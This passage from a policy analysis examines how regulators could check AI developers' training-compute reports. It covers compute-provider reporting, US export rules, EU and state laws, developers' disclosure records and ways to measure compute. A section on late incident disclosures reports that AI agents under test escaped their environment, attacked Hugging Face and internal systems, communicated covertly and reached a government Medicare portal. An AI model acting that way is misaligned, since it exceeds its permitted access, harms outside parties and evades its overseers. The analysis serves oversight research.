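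Commerce left the exact size of a reportable model to a later notice. Until then, the order's interim test covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP on a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer's 100-day run on 30,000 H100s would have been exempt from the provider's report too, because the cluster fell below the second threshold.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule that would require companies to notify it each quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 FLOP or acquired a cluster above the threshold for clusters, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send them questions. It expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

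The two proposals would hardly ever have produced two reports on the same run, because the September rule covered US companies and the January rule covered providers' foreign customers. Suppose an American developer and a French one each rent chips in Virginia for a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The American developer reports its own run, and its compute provider reports at most the cluster. The French developer has no duty to file, so only its provider reports the run. Commerce gets one report on each run and has nothing to match it with. At best, it can check that the American developer's cluster was big enough for the run it declared.

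On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, including its instruction to report foreign customers' training runs. He left in place his own 2021 order, which provides the legal basis for identifying those customers.

### What compute providers objected to

Compute providers and their trade associations objected to the cloud proposal partly because of its cost. Most of the cost would come from customer identification, since a provider would have to check a foreign customer who rents one small server for a website as well as one who rents 30,000 chips. Commerce's answer was to let each provider design procedures suited to its size and to exempt providers with good programmes against abuse from the identification duty. A narrower rule that required checks only on customers approaching the reporting threshold, as Egan and Heim proposed, would probably answer the objection better,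 because very few customers would need checking.

Providers also objected that closer monitoring would damage customers' trust, and that they often can't see whether a customer is training a model. Customers often encrypt their data, and contracts commonly limit what the provider may look at. A report could also reveal a developer's plans months before it announces a model.

The provider would only have to report what it knew, and Heim and colleagues think its billing records are enough to estimate FLOP. But Commerce also wanted the report to cover how the customer protects its model, which billing records don't show. The provider would have to ask the customer, so this part of the third-party report would be a self-report that the provider forwarded. Limiting the duty to what the provider knows also gives it a reason to avoid learning more.

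A regulator can keep reports confidential, as tax authorities do with W-2s. The September proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which restricts publication of confidential business information. This helps keep the reports from competitors, but it doesn't protect customers from a leak.

Providers also warned that they would lose business abroad. If only US providers had to identify and report foreign customers, customers who valued privacy could rent elsewhere, and the movement of deposits between tax havens suggests that some would. The usual reply is that foreign providers need the same scarce chips, most of which depend on American technology, so the United States could attach conditions to the chips, as the 2026 export rule does.

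### Developers' reports on themselves

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. (The Act calls the developer the model's "provider," which does not mean a compute provider.) According to the Act's preamble, developers can know in advance because they must allocate computing power before a large run.

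The duty has applied since August 2025 and covers models that developers place on the EU market, wherever they are trained. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed it to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But compute providers don't have to tell the Commission about training runs, so a developer that doesn't report is in much the same position as the nurse with the tutoring income, unless the Commission learns of the model another way.

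California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to determine which developers it covers, but doesn't require them to report how much compute they used. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their approach to catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Covered developers must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $50 million that GPT-4 alone may have cost to train. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. Judging by the agency model, this protection may do more than the penalty to keep developers' statements honest.

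New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. An Illinois law adds an outside audit of the developer's statements. The auditor is a third party, but it examines the developer's account instead of reporting from records it keeps for its own business. If the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, Illinois could have the same problem Gujarat had before its experiment.

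California nearly gave compute providers a role as well. SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the operator of a computing cluster to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a very large model and to assess whether the customer meant to do so. The operator would have kept records that the state attorney general could request. Developers of such models would have filed annual compliance statements with the attorney general, who could then have asked an operator which customers had trained a very large model and checked whether each had filed.

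### The export rule of November 2026

For several years, US law has barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but has let them rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in Malaysia and nearby countries grew partly by serving Chinese customers.

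The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to end this. Under the rule, in force since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives access to a significant volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

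The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a law-firm commentary in the National Law Review, puts an H100's TPP at 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. If a Malaysian data centre rents 800 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, it provides 12.7 million units and the licence requirement applies.

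The supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking about the data centre's customers. It has to get information about how the data centre screens them, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. The 2024 cloud proposal had no such presumption.

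Kraakman would call the supplier a gatekeeper, because the data centre can't operate without the supplier's chips. Neither the supplier nor the data centre is independent, though, since both earn money from the customer. The presumption and the threat of penalties have to make up for this lack of independence.

Data centres must sometimes screen more than their direct customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer outside the listed countries that trains models for a company in one of them. A data centre may therefore have to ask an Indonesian software company who its clients are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give data centres the right to ask. The firm also expects data centres to find it hard to measure TPP reliably across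 all their customers.

It also points out that the rule doesn't clearly settle whether a data centre must add up the computing power it provides to separate restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s from the same data centre, they exceed the threshold only when counted together. A single company could also rent 700 H100s from each of two data centres and stay below the threshold at both, unless the data centres are "linked", meaning that they share resources and work through a network. In that case, the rule combines the two.

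### Does anyone have to report a training run?

The rule requires some regular reporting, mostly about hardware. US-headquartered companies can receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a new licence if the exporter files monthly reports. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the required contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. A regulator could use these reports to estimate how much computing capacity a company has, but not how much it uses or for what.

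Another report does concern how the computing power is used. The licence requirement doesn't apply if the restricted company uses the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that ranks products in an online shop. The exporter must submit information to the bureau to rely on this exception. The definition of a recommender system excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The exporter is therefore vouching that the customer isn't using the chips for a language model, but it doesn't report any model's training compute.

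None of the filings described in these accounts of the rule requires anyone to report a training run or its size in FLOP. A company has to consider training when it decides whether it needs a licence, and its licence application may well describe the customer's plans. But the company applies before the chips arrive or the service begins, so the application can't show what the customer went on to run.

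The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an earlier rule published in January, lets exporters seek case-by-case approval to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. Applicants must list any remote users of the chips who are in one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent companies have headquarters there. The buyer must also screen its own customers. The bureau estimates that its application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, which can't include much of the work of gathering this information.

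The January rule also shows how an agency might try to keep a reporter independent. Before the chips leave the United States, a laboratory must test a sample of them that it chooses. The lab cannot have a financial interest in any party to the sale. Gujarat's pollution auditors might have met that requirement, even though the plants hired and paid them.

### How low the export threshold is

A company that stays just below 12 million units of TPP can't train one of today's largest models in any reasonable time. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million units correspond to 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Chips rarely run at full speed, so suppose that they achieve 40 percent of it, or 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The time needed for 10^26 FLOP is then

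10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or about ten and a half years. With 8-bit operations the chips could work about twice as fast, which would still take more than five years. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take just over a year at 16 bits.

To perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, the company would need about 29,000 H100s, nearly 40 times the export threshold. The bureau would therefore hear about a restricted customer long before that customer could carry out such a run, if suppliers and data centres comply. The low threshold also leaves room for some error when a data centre measures capacity or a customer splits its orders.

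But many customers above the threshold won't do training runs close to that size, so the bureau will have to sort through licence applications that have little to do with the largest models. The bureau also can't tell from capacity whether a customer is training one large model or using the chips for something else.

According to the National Law Review, the rule's text does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could rent more than 758 H100s in Virginia without triggering this licence requirement, though other export rules might apply. The withdrawn cloud proposal would have covered that case and required a report if the company trained a large enough model.

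The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau's authority over chip exports extends to computing services. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it that power. The bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so it could still change the threshold or clarify how to add up customers' use.

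### Which reports could an agency match?

The reporting measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Who reports | About whom or what | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order and January 2024 proposal | Compute provider | Foreign customers' training runs | Interim test: 10^26 FLOP on a cluster of 10^20 operations per second | Order revoked January 2025 |
| 2023 US order and September 2024 proposal | Developer | Its own training runs | 10^26 FLOP | Order revoked January 2025 |
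| 2023 US order and September 2024 proposal | Cluster owner | Its own cluster | 10^20 operations per second | Order revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Developer | Its own model | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developer, with an outside auditor in Illinois | Its own safety practices and incidents | In California and New York, 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties starting at $500 million in revenue | California in force; New York from January 2027 |
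| January 2026 chip rule | Exporter | Remote users linked to eight places | None by size; applies to licence applications for certain chips | In force |
| November 2026 rule, licences | Supplier or data centre operator | Computing power for companies from listed countries | 12 million TPP | In force |
| November 2026 rule, monthly reports | Exporter | Chips for US-headquartered companies in five countries | None by size; applies to advanced chips | In force |

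None of these measures gives an agency two independent reports on the size of the same training run. The EU requires a self-report on training compute but no third-party report. The US export rules produce information from third parties, but it covers chips and access rather than the size of a run, and the customer files nothing to compare it with. Suppliers and data centres may both hold records about a customer, but the supplier's copy comes from the data centre, so comparing the two would catch only clumsy mistakes.

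Combining information across borders wouldn't help much. Suppose a Chinese developer notifies the European Commission of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the US bureau has licensed a Thai data centre to give the developer 120 million units of TPP. At 40 percent of full speed, that capacity could deliver 3 × 10^25 FLOP in about 116 days, so the two figures are compatible. They would still be compatible if the developer had used the chips for a year and performed three times as much computation as it reported. The agencies would also need a legal way to share the data.

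The Commission could use its existing powers to get closer to matching. It can ask a developer for any information it needs to assess compliance, which could include the compute provider's bills. The figures would come from the provider, but the developer would hand over the bills and could leave some out. The Commission would also have to know about the model before it could ask. A regular report from the provider would remove both weaknesses, but the AI Act doesn't require one.

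Other governments have started to collect information about data centres. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use could roughly indicate how busy the chips are, but not who is using them.

The US House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it had not become law when the export rule came out. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* describes Senate proposals that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track AI chips, and press allies to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. All of these measures concern access to chips, and none, as described there, would require a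 compute provider to report a customer's training run. Any that aren't law when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

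## Case evidence: how complete AI developers' own disclosures have been

The laws in force mostly leave AI developers to report on themselves, so the need for third-party reports depends on how good these self-reports are. There is plenty of evidence that developers leave information out, and some that they report it late. There is hardly any evidence on false figures, partly because regulators have rarely had a second figure to check them against.

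### What developers publish about their computing

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of information about their flagship models, from training data to rules on misuse, with one point for each item disclosed. The researchers asked 23 companies for a report and got seven. They compiled reports on another six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then send corrections and new information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points, so some of the information had been missing only because nobody had pressed for it.

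The final average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two averages are not comparable because the researchers had since replaced or changed all but nine of the items and made several stricter. Companies cooperated less in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), all nine companies scored in both years had prepared their own reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025.

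Nine of the 100 items concern computing. They include the compute used in the final training run, the hardware, the compute provider and the energy used.

| Developer | Share of the nine compute items disclosed |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 44% |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 22% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 11% |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0% |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million and Writer put its at $7–8 million, far less than the estimate for GPT-4. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute, which are the models a regulator would care about most.

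Voluntary disclosure can also stop. AI21 Labs reported a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave none for its 2025 model.

A company that doesn't publish details of its computing isn't necessarily evading oversight, though. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep quiet about computing because they see it as a competitive advantage, and a company may well tell the European Commission, as the AI Act requires, what it hides from competitors. The index therefore shows that outsiders can't check the largest training runs, but not whether regulators can. Companies also get credit on the index for disclosing a figure, whether or not it is true.

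Under one of the scoring rules, a company could earn a point by explaining that it lacked some information and naming the party that held it. Such gaps are a problem for matching. A developer that rents its chips, for example, may have to ask the compute provider how much energy a run used. If the developer then reported that number to a regulator, checking it against the provider's report would only compare the provider's figure with itself. For matching to be a useful check on training compute, a developer would need to count the compute from its own records.

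### Outsiders' estimates

Recent US models "have not directly reported their training compute", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so the report relies on estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch can estimate compute from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the size of the model and its training data. Both methods are harder to use now that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing model size, the amount of data and the length of training for several of their largest models. If neither method is possible, Epoch can compare the model's test results with those of models whose compute it knows.

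For the newest closed models, the public sometimes has only a guess. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, estimates about 10^27 FLOP for two models, Mythos and Spud. The estimate assumes that a company used 300 megawatts of computing capacity for one run, enough for about 200,000 H100s. These chips could perform at most 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. At 40 percent of that speed, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months.

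None of these inputs comes from a developer's filing. The result would be about 0.3 × 10^27 FLOP with 16-bit operations and half the time, and 2.6 × 10^27 with twice as many chips. All these figures are above the 10^26 threshold, so a rough estimate may be enough to show that a developer should have filed a report, but it couldn't show that a developer had left half of its compute out of a report it did file.

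Estimates of a company's total capacity are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 between about 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have directly disclosed its electrical power capacity over time, which reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Even so, Epoch's range for OpenAI is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100 equivalents.

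A total also provides little information about any one run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating data and other research. The estimate covers one company in one year, and companies rarely disclose this breakdown. But if the estimate is roughly right, a developer could relabel part of a large run as experiments without making that category look unusually big.

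### Incidents that developers disclosed late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer largely by itself.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day about the attack, apparently unaware of its part in it. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Artifactory, an internal system for storing software. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

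On 21 July, OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for its agents' entry into Hugging Face's servers. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates the entry to 9 July, 12 days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the delay from 11 July. By either count, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done for most of the delay, so a duty to report incidents promptly after discovering them would have brought the disclosure forward by a day or two at most.

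OpenAI might have found out sooner what its agents were doing. According to its own technical report, they had used Artifactory to communicate in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage there in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged similar incidents in which their models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

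In another case, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Google confirmed a May incident only in September, after a press report.

Developers have also published routine documents late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Google published the documentation for Gemini 2.5 significantly late, and that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments. Meta didn't publish a technical report for Llama 4.

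In the Hugging Face and Google cases, someone outside the developer raised the matter first. Hugging Face had noticed the intruders on its own servers and had its own reasons to investigate, so it acted a little like a third-party reporter, though its first report did not name OpenAI.

Unlike the Danish audits, these cases aren't a random sample, and nobody knows how many other incidents there were, so they can't be used to calculate anything like an evasion rate. A company that investigates its own systems thoroughly and publishes the results may also look worse than one that does neither.

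The incidents also had little to do with training compute, so these delays are only indirect evidence of how developers would report it. If a compute provider had reported how many FLOP OpenAI used in July, a regulator would have learned nothing about Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. Ignorance would also be a much weaker excuse for reporting compute late, because a developer can hardly overlook a training run that takes months and tens of thousands of chips the way it can overlook what its agents are doing.

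### No finding of a false compute figure

None of these disclosures and investigations includes a regulator's finding that a developer misreported its training compute, but this is only weak evidence that developers report honestly. The European Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026, and it has no figures from compute providers to check against the developers' own. It could also resolve a discrepancy with a developer without making it public.

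The nearest thing to a false figure concerns the number of agents in the Hugging Face attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that a review by METR, an independent research institute, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly. People had previously believed there were one or two. The earlier figure could easily have been an honest mistake, but the count changed greatly once outside reviewers could see the records.

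A developer just above a reporting threshold gains by understating the compute used in a run, while one looking for investors may gain by exaggerating it. A regulator could therefore compare a developer's confidential filing with what the company tells investors, as researchers in Mexico compared employers' wage reports with what workers told interviewers. This check would be crude, and it would fail whenever the developer told both audiences the same thing or told investors nothing.

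### Inspecting developers directly

There are so few large AI developers that a government could send inspectors to them instead of asking compute providers for reports. The US Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds in 2024. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, and three developers (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) produced 42 of them. A government could require outside auditors to visit each company regularly, or place evaluators there full time.

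This is a good objection, because an inspector could learn much more than a compute provider can. An evaluator working at OpenAI in May might have noticed the agents' messages two months before the attack. Inspectors could read safety tests and ask staff about them. They could also see how a company divided its compute between experiments and large runs, which a provider's total doesn't show.

But the inspectors would need legal powers of their own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report was clearly useful, but it did not cover the agents' communication in May or their activity on 19 July, when, Axios reports, they identified a vulnerability in a machine underlying their test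 environment. There may have been good practical reasons for the narrow scope. Still, OpenAI decided what the reviewers would examine, and the pollution audits in Gujarat show how badly checks can go when the inspected company controls the terms.

Even inspectors with full legal powers would benefit from an independent figure for a developer's compute use. Suppose a developer shows them logs for training runs and experiments that total 8 × 10^26 FLOP over a quarter, and the logs are consistent with one another and with what the staff say. If the compute provider has reported 11 × 10^26 FLOP, the inspectors know to ask about the missing 3 × 10^26. Without that report, they would have to discover for themselves that logs were missing, in a company whose staff know its systems far better than they do.

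Inspectors also can't visit a developer they don't know about. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI teams within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Most of the rest presumably serves many smaller customers and ordinary products, so the estimate doesn't imply that there are dozens of secret developers. But a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need only about 29,000 H100s. Stanford HAI puts world capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so such a run would take up less than half a percent of the capacity that the five leading developers don't use.

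Public lists of models don't solve this. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These counts cover only models that developers have announced and whose compute Epoch can estimate. They would miss a company that trained a large model and kept it for its own use. The regulator would learn about that company from its compute provider's report, but only if the company had rented its chips.

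The cost of inspection also rises with the number of large models, but more slowly, because one company can produce many of them. Permanent inspectors at 15 companies seem affordable. If several times as many companies crossed the threshold, a regulator would have to decide where to send its inspectors first. Providers' reports would help it choose, since the developers' own filings would be a poor guide to which of them were hiding something.

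## Technical evidence: what a compute provider can measure

A hospital that reports a nurse's wage copies the figure from its payroll. A compute provider has no such record of the FLOP used in a training run, because it charges for chips and hours. It has to convert those into FLOP and work out whether the customer was training a model.

### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and read the privacy policies of several more, to find out what data providers collect.

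| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type of chip, number of chips, hours | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Readings from the cluster | Power, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
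| Readings from each machine | How heavily the chips and their memory are working | At some providers | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | No | Not applicable |

The billing records come closest to the payroll accounts in the agency model, though they contain nothing about the AI model. Both companies have a reason to check them, because the provider loses money if they show too few hours and the customer loses money if they show too many.

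Providers generally promise not to look at a customer's code or data, except when the law requires it or when they need to keep the machines running. Some newer chips have a sealed area that could let a customer prove a single fact about a run, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues thought this was promising in 2024, but nobody had yet fully validated it in commercial use.

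### From chip-hours to FLOP

The basic estimate, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting, is a multiplication:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak operations that it performs. It is always below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and sit idle when something breaks.

Suppose a customer rents 30,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips could perform at most 2.3 × 10^26 operations.

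| Assumed utilization | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 30% | 7.0 × 10^25 | No |

The bill is the same in all three rows. The customer crosses the 10^26 FLOP threshold if utilization is above about 43 percent, but the bill doesn't show utilization. A provider with only billing records therefore can't tell whether this customer reached the threshold.

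Peak speed is also uncertain because the customer chooses the number format. If the customer used the faster 8-bit format throughout, the break-even utilization would fall to about 21 percent.

"Utilization" sometimes means the share of time that a chip is busy. This share is usually higher than the utilization the formula calls for, because a busy chip may still be waiting for data. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of power use, reports that utilization often approaches 80 percent during training, which presumably refers to busy time. A provider that used 80 percent in the formula would report 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP for the customer above, which is probably far too high.

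Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. For the same inputs and a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, the formula gives 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. They may have assumed a slower chip or rounded generously. A difference of this size would matter to a regulator, because two providers could report quite different totals for identical bills. The rule would have to prescribe the formula, including the peak speed for each chip and the utilization to assume when nobody has measured it.

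Bills are much more useful for ruling customers out. A customer with 10,000 of these chips for 30 days could perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations, or twice that with 8-bit numbers, so it can't have carried out a run of 10^26 FLOP at that provider. The total is only an upper limit for any single run, since the customer may have done several things at once. The provider could therefore use bills to rule out nearly all its customers and look more closely at the few that remain.

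### Narrowing the estimate

For those few, a provider could read the counters on its chips, which record how many instructions the chips have executed, and so measure utilization instead of assuming it. The provider may need a tool from the chip's manufacturer to read the counters, and Heim and colleagues think the provider should explain the practice in its terms of service. The count would still be an upper limit on the compute used for the finished model, because some operations go into work the developer discards.

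In principle, the provider can also estimate computation from power use, by multiplying the energy the chips consumed by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the second number is hard to determine. Chips also use energy to move data and lose some through leakage, and their efficiency depends on temperature and wear. The same energy consumption can therefore correspond to different amounts of computation.

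A more ambitious idea is to have the hardware count the computation. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding a secure processor that tracks how much computation went into each intermediate result and passes this on with the result as a "receipt", so that the finished model would come with a total. Unlike a bill, this total would separate the operations that produced a particular model from everything else the customer did. But it requires new hardware, and the design is at an early stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

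### The developer's own count

A developer can count compute in a different way, from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is six operations for every parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) and every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of the six come from running the text through the model, and four from working out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 10^12 parameters that trains on 15 × 10^12 tokens needs about

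6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

European Commission guidelines accept two methods of estimating compute, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes both methods and warns that compute is hard to count for complex architectures. Some models, for instance, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

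Having two methods helps with matching because the provider can estimate compute from its hardware and the developer from its model, without either needing the other's figure. If the developer with 30,000 chips declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the provider's records imply a utilization of 39 percent, which is believable. If it declares 3 × 10^25, they imply 13 percent, and the regulator has good reason to ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

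This check is looser than the one on bank interest, where the two figures should agree to the dollar. If the regulator accepts any utilization between 30 and 50 percent, a developer that achieved 50 percent could understate its compute by 40 percent without raising suspicion. In this example, that would move the run from above 10^26 to below it. Measuring utilization would remove most of this leeway, so a regulator that wants to match figures near a threshold probably needs readings from the chips as well as bills.

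### How training differs from inference

The estimates so far cover all the work on the rented chips. Much of that work may be inference (using a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions). *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about one part training to four parts inference. If a developer with that ratio did all its computing with one provider, its total use would be five times its training compute.

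Training and inference put different demands on the hardware. In inference, a chip runs data through the model and produces an answer. In training, it also works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, then updates the parameters. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so training takes roughly three times as much energy per token.

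The power draw of a large training run also rises and falls in a regular cycle, often about once a second, because thousands of chips compute at the same time, pause to exchange results and start again. The power draw of inference depends on user requests, which arrive irregularly. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, cite a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3 percent of power capacity spare, because the chips peaked together, while inference left about 21 percent.

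Numerical precision does not reliably distinguish training from inference. Some people expected training to need more precise numbers, but developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, as Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They consider changes to the model's parameters in memory a better sign of training, and thought developing a way to monitor them might take up to three years.

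### Tests of classifiers

In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged it "likely feasible" for providers to recognise large-scale training. They relied mostly on studies of much smaller jobs, including one that identified ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high in practice. Researchers have since tested directly whether training can be distinguished from other workloads.

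Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used Nvidia chips' built-in sensors, which record measurements such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped an external probe around a chip's power cables. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on an entire data centre's power supply. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a chip's current was consistent with the work its operator declared.

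| Test | Data | Result | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy; 3.1% false positives | Nobody tampers with the sensor readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one chip, with 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97% accuracy on models that the classifier had not seen | An inspector can attach a probe |
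| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, with 1% false alarms | Real data centres resemble the simulation |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one chip, with one small model | At least 99.9% of five-second stretches of undeclared training detected | The reference recording is complete and honest |

The sensor test is the most relevant to a compute provider, which could collect these readings today without slowing its customers down. The classifier was also at least 99.4 percent accurate on chip models it had not been trained on. A customer who rents chips normally controls only its own software, so it can't easily alter the provider's sensor readings. An operator that owns its chips could alter them, and Rahman and Tajdari say their result would then hold only with tamper-resistant hardware.

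A classifier with 98 percent accuracy can still produce more false alarms than correct flags when training jobs are rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training. At the rates in this test, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of the 20, but also about 30 of the other 980, so most of the flagged customers would have done nothing reportable. This is a reason to start with the bills. If only ten customers were billed for enough chips for a very large run, a 3 percent false-positive rate would produce few false alarms.

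Kimpson's test is the closest to matching in tax. The verifier records the chip's electrical current while it does the kinds of work the operator has declared, then looks for later readings that differ from the recording. The test needs no examples of forbidden work. It detected all 188 complete episodes of training that Kimpson hid among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

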